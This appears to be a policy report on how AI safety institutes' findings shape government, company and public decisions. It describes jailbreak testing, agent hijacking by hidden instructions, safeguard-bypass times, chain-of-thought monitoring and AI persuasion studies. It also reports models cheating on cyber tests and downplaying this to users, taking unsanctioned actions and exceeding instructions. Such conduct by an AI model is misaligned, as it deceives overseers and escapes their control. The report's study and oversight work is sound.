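Burnham told the committee that the world was "at the tipping point" where AI could start to do serious harm. In a slightly weaker statement, his office described the world as "approaching" a tipping point. A tipping point normally means a level beyond which change is hard to stop or reverse. The quoted parts of the letter contain no such claim, so this seems to be Burnham's own interpretation.

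He then set out a principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and four "guardrails" for other governments to agree on. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, these are that:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
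- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is used for good, for example in science and medicine, and kept away from bad actors.

The first follows naturally from the directors' warning, but the last has little to do with it, since a model could escape human control even in a well-run hospital laboratory.

Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Some of his other announcements relate more closely to the letter than others.

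| Announcement | Link to the quoted parts of the letter | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| G20 agreement on human control of AI | Responds to the warning about oversight | Britain's turn in the G20 presidency; talks with AI company leaders |
| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Indirect | AI's growing importance in politics; Burnham had already given his AI minister a Cabinet seat |
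| UK AISI's help for other countries, and independent evaluations for companies | Fits the concern about weak safety techniques | Extends work the institute already did |
| Investigation of the attack on the work and pensions ministry, and a review of cyber defences in every department | None | The attack itself |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services | None | Already in the Budget |
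| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with a review of whether it should cover government services | None | A wider effort to protect essential services |

Several of these would give UK AISI more to do, including the international standards whose details Burnham wants it to publish before the next G20 meeting. An institute can gain money and importance by warning of danger. The directors ask for neither in the published quotations, and the Budget money came before the letter, but this incentive is still a good reason to want the evidence behind such a warning published with it.

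Others drew different conclusions from the same events. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, whether or not AI companies agree. Tom Ough argued in UnHerd that Britain could gain influence by building far more data centres and working with open-weight models, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks. President Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The first three proposals are each consistent with the quoted sentences of the letter.

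### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The US institute has given a different kind of advice. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI, as the institute was then called, to study Chinese frontier models, including whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. At the end of September, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every performance benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

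The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common technique to get around safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using frontier American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

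CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement of the test results that the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In Britain, the directors' conclusion and the Prime Minister's response were at least separate documents.

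His conclusion goes well beyond them. A bank choosing a model to read its customers' emails has good reason to worry about the hijacking result. But CAISI tested models from only one company in one country, so it learned nothing about French or Canadian models, which are also foreign to an American buyer.

The cost comparison has a similar problem. It uses one cheap American model, while Claude Opus 4 cost far more per token than DeepSeek. CAISI's defenders can reply that a sensible customer buys the cheapest model that does the job well enough, so the cheap American model is the right comparison. The comparison supports the claim that an American model was the better bargain on these tests, but not the broader claim that American models were cheaper.

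The safeguard comparison also depends on the attack technique used. American developers may have trained their models to resist a well-known technique, so an 8% failure rate against it is weak evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker. UK AISI has also broken American models' safeguards, though it took more effort. A counterargument is that many real criminals use well-known techniques, and a model that fails against one 94% of the time gives them what they want immediately.

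The comparison is also uneven as a test of the models themselves, because DeepSeek publishes its models for download, while most American companies run theirs on their own computers and can add extra filters. But people who download DeepSeek's models do get them without those filters. A direct comparison with gpt-oss, an American model that is also available for download, would avoid most of the problem.

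The test of political narratives is the hardest to defend as a neutral measurement. Somebody has to decide which statements count as misleading, and CAISI published no matching result for narratives that favour the American government. Testing for only one government's propaganda can't show which models are more politically biased overall, although an agency buying a Chinese model would want to know whether it repeats Chinese government propaganda, as it may well do. British ministers kept UK AISI away from such judgements when they removed bias and free speech from its remit.

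The security results seem useful, but the political conclusion seems much too broad. Readers can separate the two fairly easily because CAISI published its numbers. They could not have done so if CAISI had only briefed Lutnick and he had announced the conclusion.

### Advice from many countries at once

The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to avoid this problem by belonging to no single government. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Britain commissioned it and UK AISI hosted the secretariat, as DSIT told Parliament when the first full edition came out in early 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026.

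Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, chaired both editions. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The writers mostly assess the strength of other people's research and describe where experts disagree. This can help a government that has no institute of its own and would otherwise have to rely on what companies say about their products.

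The report has a rule against recommending specific policies. This rule probably makes the report possible, since governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on what the studies found. The writers also don't have to negotiate every recommendation until it is too vague to use.

Bengio and his colleagues say that governments face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. Each government still has to decide which mistake would be worse.

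The main weakness of the International AI Safety Report is speed. It added two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up. Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated network attack, appeared about two months after the 2026 edition. An institute's own testers are more useful to a minister who has to make a decision this week, but the international report is better for judging whether those testers are unusually alarmed.

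### Did the advice change anything?

Showing that advice changed a decision requires knowing what the minister would have done without it. Usually nobody knows this, and that may include the minister.

In a typical case, two British ministers wrote an open letter on 15 April 2026 warning business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). UK AISI had just reported that Mythos Preview was much better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. The timing alone does not show that the institute's finding led to the letter.

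But Anthropic had already announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published his own warning in the Financial Times at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Either might have been enough to prompt ministers to write to businesses. The institute's test may have given them the confidence to repeat a claim that could otherwise have looked like company publicity. That would be a real contribution, but it is hard to prove.

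Burnham's earlier views are better documented. According to The Week, the Financial Times described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that by September he was telling MPs that AI posed risks to national security but could help to keep the country safe. By the end of November he was calling for an international agreement to keep humans in control. The biggest change in his position came right after the letter.

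Several other events came just before it. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced some services offline the previous week. Burnham told MPs that it was "enabled using AI tools", although his office said only that its speed and nature "suggested" this and that investigations were continuing. The Bank of England had warned about frontier AI that same week. The National Cyber Security Centre had said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Burnham said November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street also needed to show that it had a grip on the issue.

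The dates also cast doubt on the letter's influence. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. A Cabinet committee and a G20 agenda also usually take longer than a Sunday evening to design. 10 Downing Street said Burnham had been talking to the institute "over recent days", so its advice may well have influenced him before the letter existed. In that case the letter was mostly a public record of advice he had already heard, and perhaps a way to show voters and other governments that experts agreed with him.

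Britain and the US both have a government institute that tests frontier models, yet their leaders have reached nearly opposite conclusions about guardrails. Having such an institute therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious policy. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including that most of the companies are based in the US, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the institutes' advice.

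The institute's influence is easier to see in what Burnham said about AI that builds its own successors than in the investigation and review of cyber defences he announced. Almost any prime minister would have ordered those after an attack that took a large ministry's services offline. The attack gave him much less reason to talk about AI building its successors, an idea that must have come from people who follow the research closely, and he used the institute's words for it. But he had also just spent part of his weekend on the phone with two people who run AI companies, and they could have told him the same thing.

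## How findings change what companies do

Companies that build frontier models can act on a finding much faster than governments can. When an institute privately reports a way past a model's safeguards, the developer can strengthen them and ask for a retest, ideally before release. But the developer decides what to change and when to release the model, and it usually writes most of the public account of what happened.

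### Finding, fixing and retesting

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A *universal jailbreak* works on many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each one.

From May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. It also let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week until after both products were released.

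UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says it responded to some by changing the products, to some by changing how it enforced its policies, and to some by retraining the filters that flag dangerous material. It doesn't say that it fixed every weakness before release. Towards the end of the testing, UK AISI could still defeat the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings that would probably get a real attacker banned.

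The US institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws only when it tested the released version. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, though customers had already been using the affected product.

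Both institutes also tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses they found. Anthropic patched some individually. It redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. When it wrote the post in September 2025, Anthropic was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards, which suggests it hadn't finished dealing with that weakness, although customers already had both models.

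The institutes' own accounts of this work are brief. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the testing is meant to inform governments and help developers, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same, but also credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Only OpenAI has publicly reported the UK institute's view that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger.

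UK AISI and OpenAI did not complete the cycle of testing, fixing and retesting for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In six hours of work on the model's cyber safeguards, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI made several changes, but the version it then gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, after its internal Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient.

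OpenAI disclosed the failed check in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model. It also reported that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified. The weakness UK AISI found may well have been fixed too, but nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed this. Repeating a known attack should take much less time than inventing one, so waiting for a working version probably wouldn't have delayed the launch by much.

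Some of the problems that institutes find are harder to fix than a faulty filter. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber tasks, the model tried to cheat in 12% of runs, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In a separate test that tempted it to cheat, it often called a strategy cheating in its private reasoning and then played this down to the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes these results but mentions no change to the model in response. OpenAI thinks that similar cheating in METR's tests may partly come from training the model to be persistent, which is also part of what makes it useful.

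OpenAI released Sol in July. On 3 August, UK AISI told the company that the model had taken unsanctioned actions during the institute's July cyber tests. OpenAI promised to bring institutes, other evaluators and rival developers together to make such testing safer. Safer testing could protect bystanders, but it wouldn't make a model less likely to exceed its instructions. GPT-6 Astra, released a month later, carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than Sol had. Feedback seems to work well for fixing specific flaws in a safeguard, but there is much less evidence that it changes tendencies that come from training.

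### How much stronger the safeguards have become

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) recorded a roughly 40-fold increase in the time the institute's experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse, but its other comparisons suggest that progress has been uneven.

| What UK AISI compared | Expert time, weaker defence | Expert time, stronger defence |
|---|---|---|
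| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than 10 times as long |
| One model, on other misuse and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model anyone can download and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of models and one of the most heavily defended types of request. A model that resists attempts to bypass its safeguards for five hours on biology requests can still fail in 10 minutes on another type.

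It also measures how hard the attack was to find. Once the experts had found one, the later model still complied with 89% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the earlier model. UK AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate the real risk, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

The experts defeated the earlier model with a weakness that was already public, but they needed a new attack for the later one. If somebody published that attack before the developer blocked it, other people could copy it without doing seven hours of work. But a novice starting from nothing would probably need far longer than UK AISI's experts did.

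UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so stronger safeguards mostly delay criminals who want a model's help. The delay is useful if hospitals and software companies improve their defences before criminals can easily get the same help from a cheaper model.

The institutes deserve some credit for the improvement, but probably not most of it. The AI Security Institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and money companies put into them. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

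The companies also do far more testing than the institutes. OpenAI's three other campaigns to test its biological safeguards in 2025 took more than 5,000 hours. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Astra refused many more harmful cyber requests than Sol, which OpenAI credited to new training techniques.

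Hours are a poor measure of usefulness, though, since a single report from the institutes led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. The best evidence that the institutes add something is that CAISI found two flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed in a product the company had already tested and released.

Comparing companies that work with the institutes to those that don't wouldn't show how much the institutes contribute. A company that invites government testers probably already cares more about safeguards, so it might have stronger ones even if the testers achieved nothing. The 40-fold comparison can't show this either, because UK AISI doesn't name the two models or say what its feedback contributed to the second.

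### Research agreements

In December 2025, UK AISI and Google DeepMind extended their work together from testing models to joint research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced on the company's behalf that the two would share models, data and ideas and publish reports together. They named three subjects:

- **Monitoring a model's reasoning.** Many models write out a "chain of thought" before answering, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble.
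- **Social and emotional effects.** A chatbot can follow its instructions correctly and still be bad for someone's wellbeing.
- **Economic effects.** The researchers plan to simulate real work tasks and have experts score them, which may help to predict how AI will affect jobs.

The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* names only the reasoning and economic work among its initial subjects.

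Joint research addresses broader questions than product testing. Testers of a new Gemini model might check whether that model hides its intentions from a monitor, while joint researchers would study whether reading a chain of thought is a reliable way to catch any model that does so. The research doesn't identify a fault for the company to fix before a launch, but its results could improve later tests of other companies' models. The company also helps choose the questions and write the conclusions, which would be unacceptable in a test of its own product.

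UK AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind makes it reasonable to ask whether the institute can still be objective about Google's models. When Fortune asked William Isaac of Google DeepMind about this, he said that the research was "a separate kind of relationship" and concerned future questions rather than current models. He also said that no money changed hands and that the researchers would publish their results. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, notes that Isaac did not directly address the effect on UK AISI's objectivity. Publication lets outsiders check the joint research, but it doesn't help them tell whether the institute has become more lenient when it tests Gemini.

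The research agreement is also part of a larger deal. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Under the same memorandum, Google is to explore a version of Gemini for government departments and another for England's school curriculum. The memorandum lasts 36 months, is not legally binding, and gives Google no advantage in competing for government contracts. This last term protects rival suppliers, but neither the memorandum nor the research announcements include a promise to use different staff for the testing and the joint research. Nothing suggests that the partnership has affected a test so far, and separating the staff would make it easier to trust that it won't affect future ones.

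### Companies that buy AI

Banks, health providers and companies that run critical infrastructure need to know how other people's AI might harm them and whether the AI they buy will work safely.

Institutes' published findings are most useful to companies for defending against cyberattacks. If a water company learns that frontier models can take over weakly defended networks, it can fix known flaws sooner and separate its industrial equipment from its office computers. Both steps make sense whichever model an attacker chooses and whatever AI products the company buys.

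The findings help much less with choosing a product. UK AISI's Trends Report doesn't name the companies behind its safeguard results, and the institute says the report isn't meant to compare specific models. A hospital can't tell from it whether a supplier's model took 10 minutes or seven hours to break. The hospital can still ask the supplier whether an institute tested the model and whether anyone retested the version now on sale, which seems well worth doing after what happened with GPT-5.5.

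Even when a test result names the model, it may not cover the risks that matter to a company using that model. Tests of biological safeguards measure whether a malicious user can get help making a weapon. A hospital is unlikely to worry about its nurses doing that, but it needs to know whether a chatbot will miss a dangerous combination of drugs.

Developers' own tests sometimes come closer. On OpenAI's test of how well models help clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 out of 100, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5. This is a reason to prefer the newer model, but a hospital can learn little from it about how either model would perform with its own records, instructions and staff. The hospital would have to test that itself or pay someone else to.

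CAISI's hijacking result is more relevant to a bank, and CAISI named the DeepSeek model it tested. But the danger also depends on what the bank lets the agent do. A hijacked agent that can only draft replies for staff to check will do much less damage than one that can move money.

Findings about how models tend to behave can inform the same choice. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment for business readers by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports UK AISI's finding that Astra would still take actions outside its instructions. A customer that uses an agent to process invoices could require the agent to get a person's approval before changing anything outside the invoice system.

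### Whether testing gives companies official approval

Voluntary testing may give developers a mark of official approval without obliging them to act on the results. British ministers tried to prevent this in 2023 by ruling out any declaration that a system was safe. Customers who hear that the government tested a model may still assume that it passed.

Companies use the institutes' names in public. Anthropic lists testing by UK AISI and CAISI in its account of its voluntary commitments, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems". The GPT-5.5 case shows that a company can release a model while an institute's check of its safeguards is incomplete and still list the institute among its testers.

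There is less evidence that anyone is misled. Neither company claims in these documents that an institute approved a model, and OpenAI's system cards include some embarrassing results. To show that testing works as an endorsement, somebody would have to find out whether customers or officials trust a model more after hearing about the test, and whether they know its results. A survey of buyers could do this fairly cheaply.

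Defenders of the arrangement can reply that confidential, voluntary feedback gets faults fixed sooner, as with OpenAI's one-day repair. Anthropic also says that deeper access, including internal documents and live scores from its filters, helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. At critical times the teams were in contact every day. A company legally required to cooperate might hand over only what the law demanded.

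This reply is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from the companies, and they can choose which repairs to describe. Nobody has compared these repairs with those made under a compulsory system, so the evidence doesn't show that voluntary testing is faster.

The reply also links confidentiality to voluntary access, though one doesn't require the other. Keeping a working jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it is clearly sensible, because publishing it would help criminals. That reason would apply just as well if the law required companies to give access, and it doesn't justify releasing a model before anyone has repeated the test.

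Developers could state in each system card which of an institute's findings they had fixed and whether the institute had retested the released version. This would answer much of the criticism without revealing any attack. OpenAI nearly did this for GPT-5.5, which is how outsiders know that the final check failed.

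## What researchers, civil society and the public receive

An AI company that works with an institute gets private reports on its own model's flaws. Most people outside government and the companies depend on what the institutes choose to share: testing software, grants, published research and, in the US, membership of a consortium. Researchers get a fair amount from this, but civil society groups, such as charities, trade unions and consumer bodies, get much less.

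### Free software for testing models

In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its evaluations, for anyone to use or modify. In Inspect, each evaluation is a *task* with three parts. The *dataset* is a list of questions with the right answers or marking guidance. The *solver* is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and the *scorer* marks that answer.

The documentation for the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* includes a simple test of whether a model can keep track of what people know. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. Models can phrase "the pantry" in many ways, so another AI model scores the answer as right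 or wrong.

Keeping the parts separate lets a researcher run the same task on models from several companies and compare them. The researcher can also keep the model and change the solver to see how much of the score depends on the prompting. Inspect keeps a log of every run, so two teams that get different scores can look for the reason.

Other evaluators use Inspect. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build, according to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). METR has built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect. AISI also helped both organisations and the US institute adopt its *sandboxing* tools, which isolate an AI agent so that it can't affect anything outside the test. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection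 has over 200 ready-made evaluations.

Serious testing also needs computers, security and a way to control costs. The Engineering Playbook, which UK AISI published on 18 June 2026, explains how the institute handles these. It has five layers:

- **Evaluate** covers the testing framework itself.
- **Isolate** covers how to contain a test according to its risk.
- **Connect** covers how to audit and pay for the use of companies' models.
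- **Run** covers the researcher's workspace, including data and computing.
- **Scale** covers how to run the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer.

A researcher can use one layer without the others, and the playbook links to the code where UK AISI has released it.

Five weeks after publishing this advice, UK AISI ran the July cyber tests in which its agents reached real people on the internet. Good containment tools don't help much if testers give an agent too much access. The institute published an update on its security changes in October.

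Inspect and the playbook make it much easier for a university team to test a model that is already public. They don't provide access to unreleased models, so the team still can't repeat UK AISI's pre-release tests before a launch.

### Grants for outside researchers

UK AISI has run three main grant programmes:

| Programme | Total | Size of each grant | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 projects, announced February 2026 |
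| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Opened March 2025; no awards listed on its 2025 page |
| Systemic Safety Grants | At most £4 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 projects, announced April 2025 |

The Alignment Project funds research on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to follow human intentions and remain under human control. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Another grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including by making them forget things.

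OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. It seems fair for companies to help pay for research on the dangers of their products, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise them. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assess proposals, which reduces this problem because applicants don't have to ask a company for money directly.

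In February the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute's website for the project, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The website gives no reason for the change. This uncertainty makes it hard for a university to hire people for work that may take several years.

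The Systemic Safety Grants deal more with AI in everyday settings. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists projects on medical chatbots, AI agents in judicial decisions and AI in high-hazard industries. The programme was also to develop training on AI risks for union workers. Civil society organisations could apply, according to *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), but most winners were universities, and no campaign group or trade union appears among the lead organisations.

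The 20 projects were supposed to produce useful findings within 12 months. The AI Security Institute's *Blog*, which lists the institute's public work up to late October 2026, has no post on their results. The researchers may have published their own papers, but anyone who wants to know what the public got for the money would have to look for them one by one.

The Challenge Fund is for academics and non-profits studying AI security. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund's budget at £5 million. In 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page explained how to apply but listed no winners. It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its results.

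Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its most valuable asset. Those staff help grant applicants improve their projects, which an ordinary funding body might struggle to do. But this help takes time away from testing, and other public bodies can also fund research.

### What the persuasion studies found

UK AISI's research on political persuasion concerns the public more directly than most of its work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK.

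Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statements again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to each voter, a common worry about AI, added only about 0.4 points.

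Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. The researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. They got a bigger gain, about 3 points, by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small model. This made the small model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger model. A law that covered only the largest models would therefore miss some very persuasive systems. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations, and a small campaign would struggle to collect that many.

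The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims look more like a side effect of making many claims quickly than the reason people changed their minds.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Their preprint, dated June and since updated, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the table, the shift in opinion is the difference from a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

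| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Their coaching was another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared each group with the AI in the same study (the 4.6 in the table comes from a different calculation). But the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

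The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A messaging service could try similar limits on automated accounts, but this experiment doesn't show how well they would work in practice.

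The researchers also had eighteen canvassers from a fundraising firm compete with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI was three times as effective, but the difference was only 15p, and the money came from a bonus that people had just received.

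These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A single chat long before an election would probably do very little, but the experiment can't show whether the effects of many chats would add up.

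There are other reasons to be careful about applying the results to elections. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, while a real voter can ignore a message. Text also probably suits a chatbot better than a canvasser. Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do, either. The same group studied real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) and found that AI's effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated.

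Neither main paper identifies an election rule or a campaign that changed because of this work. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. But a campaign could do this simply because AI is cheaper than staff. It would be much better evidence of influence if an election regulator cited the findings in a new rule.

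A campaign could also use the research to become more persuasive, whether or not its claims are true. UK AISI doesn't let the researchers share most of the transcripts, because they could help somebody train a persuasion model and often contain personal data. The researchers have published their code, the data behind the results and 24 example conversations. Outsiders can therefore check the statistics, but they can't search most of the conversations for anything the researchers missed.

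### Membership of the NIST consortium

Grants and published studies give outsiders little say over what an institute does next, but the NIST AI consortium might give them more. NIST set it up in 2024, alongside the US institute, to get advice from companies, universities and other organisations on measuring AI safety. It started with about 200 members and grew to about 280.

NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The change followed a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan, and existing members have to sign an amendment accepting it. The consortium now has six groups, which work on testing, risks and impacts, the science of measurement, bias and other limitations of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. Civil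 society groups can use the consortium to work on bias, which is not on the US institute's own list of priorities.

FedScoop mainly complains that outsiders can't tell what the consortium has done, because NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or achievements. Keeping some discussions secret may let members speak more freely, especially about weapons, but that doesn't explain why NIST can't publish a list of what the groups have produced. Without one, a charity considering joining can't tell whether similar members have changed anything.

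NIST also wants members with relevant technical capabilities and accepts them on a first-come, first-served basis. A large company can assign an engineer and apply the same week, but a patients' group may have no engineer, even if it knows a lot about how medical software fails.

### Why civil society gets less

UK AISI says its purpose is to inform governments so they can keep the public safe. The public is supposed to benefit from its work, but is not its main audience.

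Secrecy also affects civil society more than the other audiences. A company sees the results for its own model, and officials can read a confidential report, but a charity has only the public version. The institute keeps some of its methods confidential so that developers can't game the tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. This is a sensible reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model on them, but a much weaker reason to hide which models the institute has tested once those models are on sale.

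People also have few formal ways to complain or comment. They can suggest changes to Inspect, apply for a grant or ask an MP to raise a question. But UK AISI isn't a regulator, so somebody harmed by a chatbot can't get a ruling or compensation from it. Its remit is narrow, especially since February 2025, when ministers removed bias and free speech from it. A group that campaigns against biased hiring software would probably have to take its evidence elsewhere.

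### Testing AI where people use it

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, interviewed dozens of experts on evaluation and on safety in other industries. In the institute's *Safety first?* (2024), Davies, Strait and Birtwistle argued that testers can't judge whether an AI system is safe without considering who will use it and for what. Regulators approve a cancer drug for a particular use, so they can weigh its side effects against its benefits to those patients. By contrast, a test of GPT-4 alone shows very little about the safety of an app built on it.

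Suppose a council gives its housing staff a chatbot that summarises applications. The model might do well on a general summarising test but still leave out a disability that should move a family up the waiting list. Staff might also come to trust the summaries and stop reading the applications. Testers would probably miss this unless they watched people use the chatbot at work.

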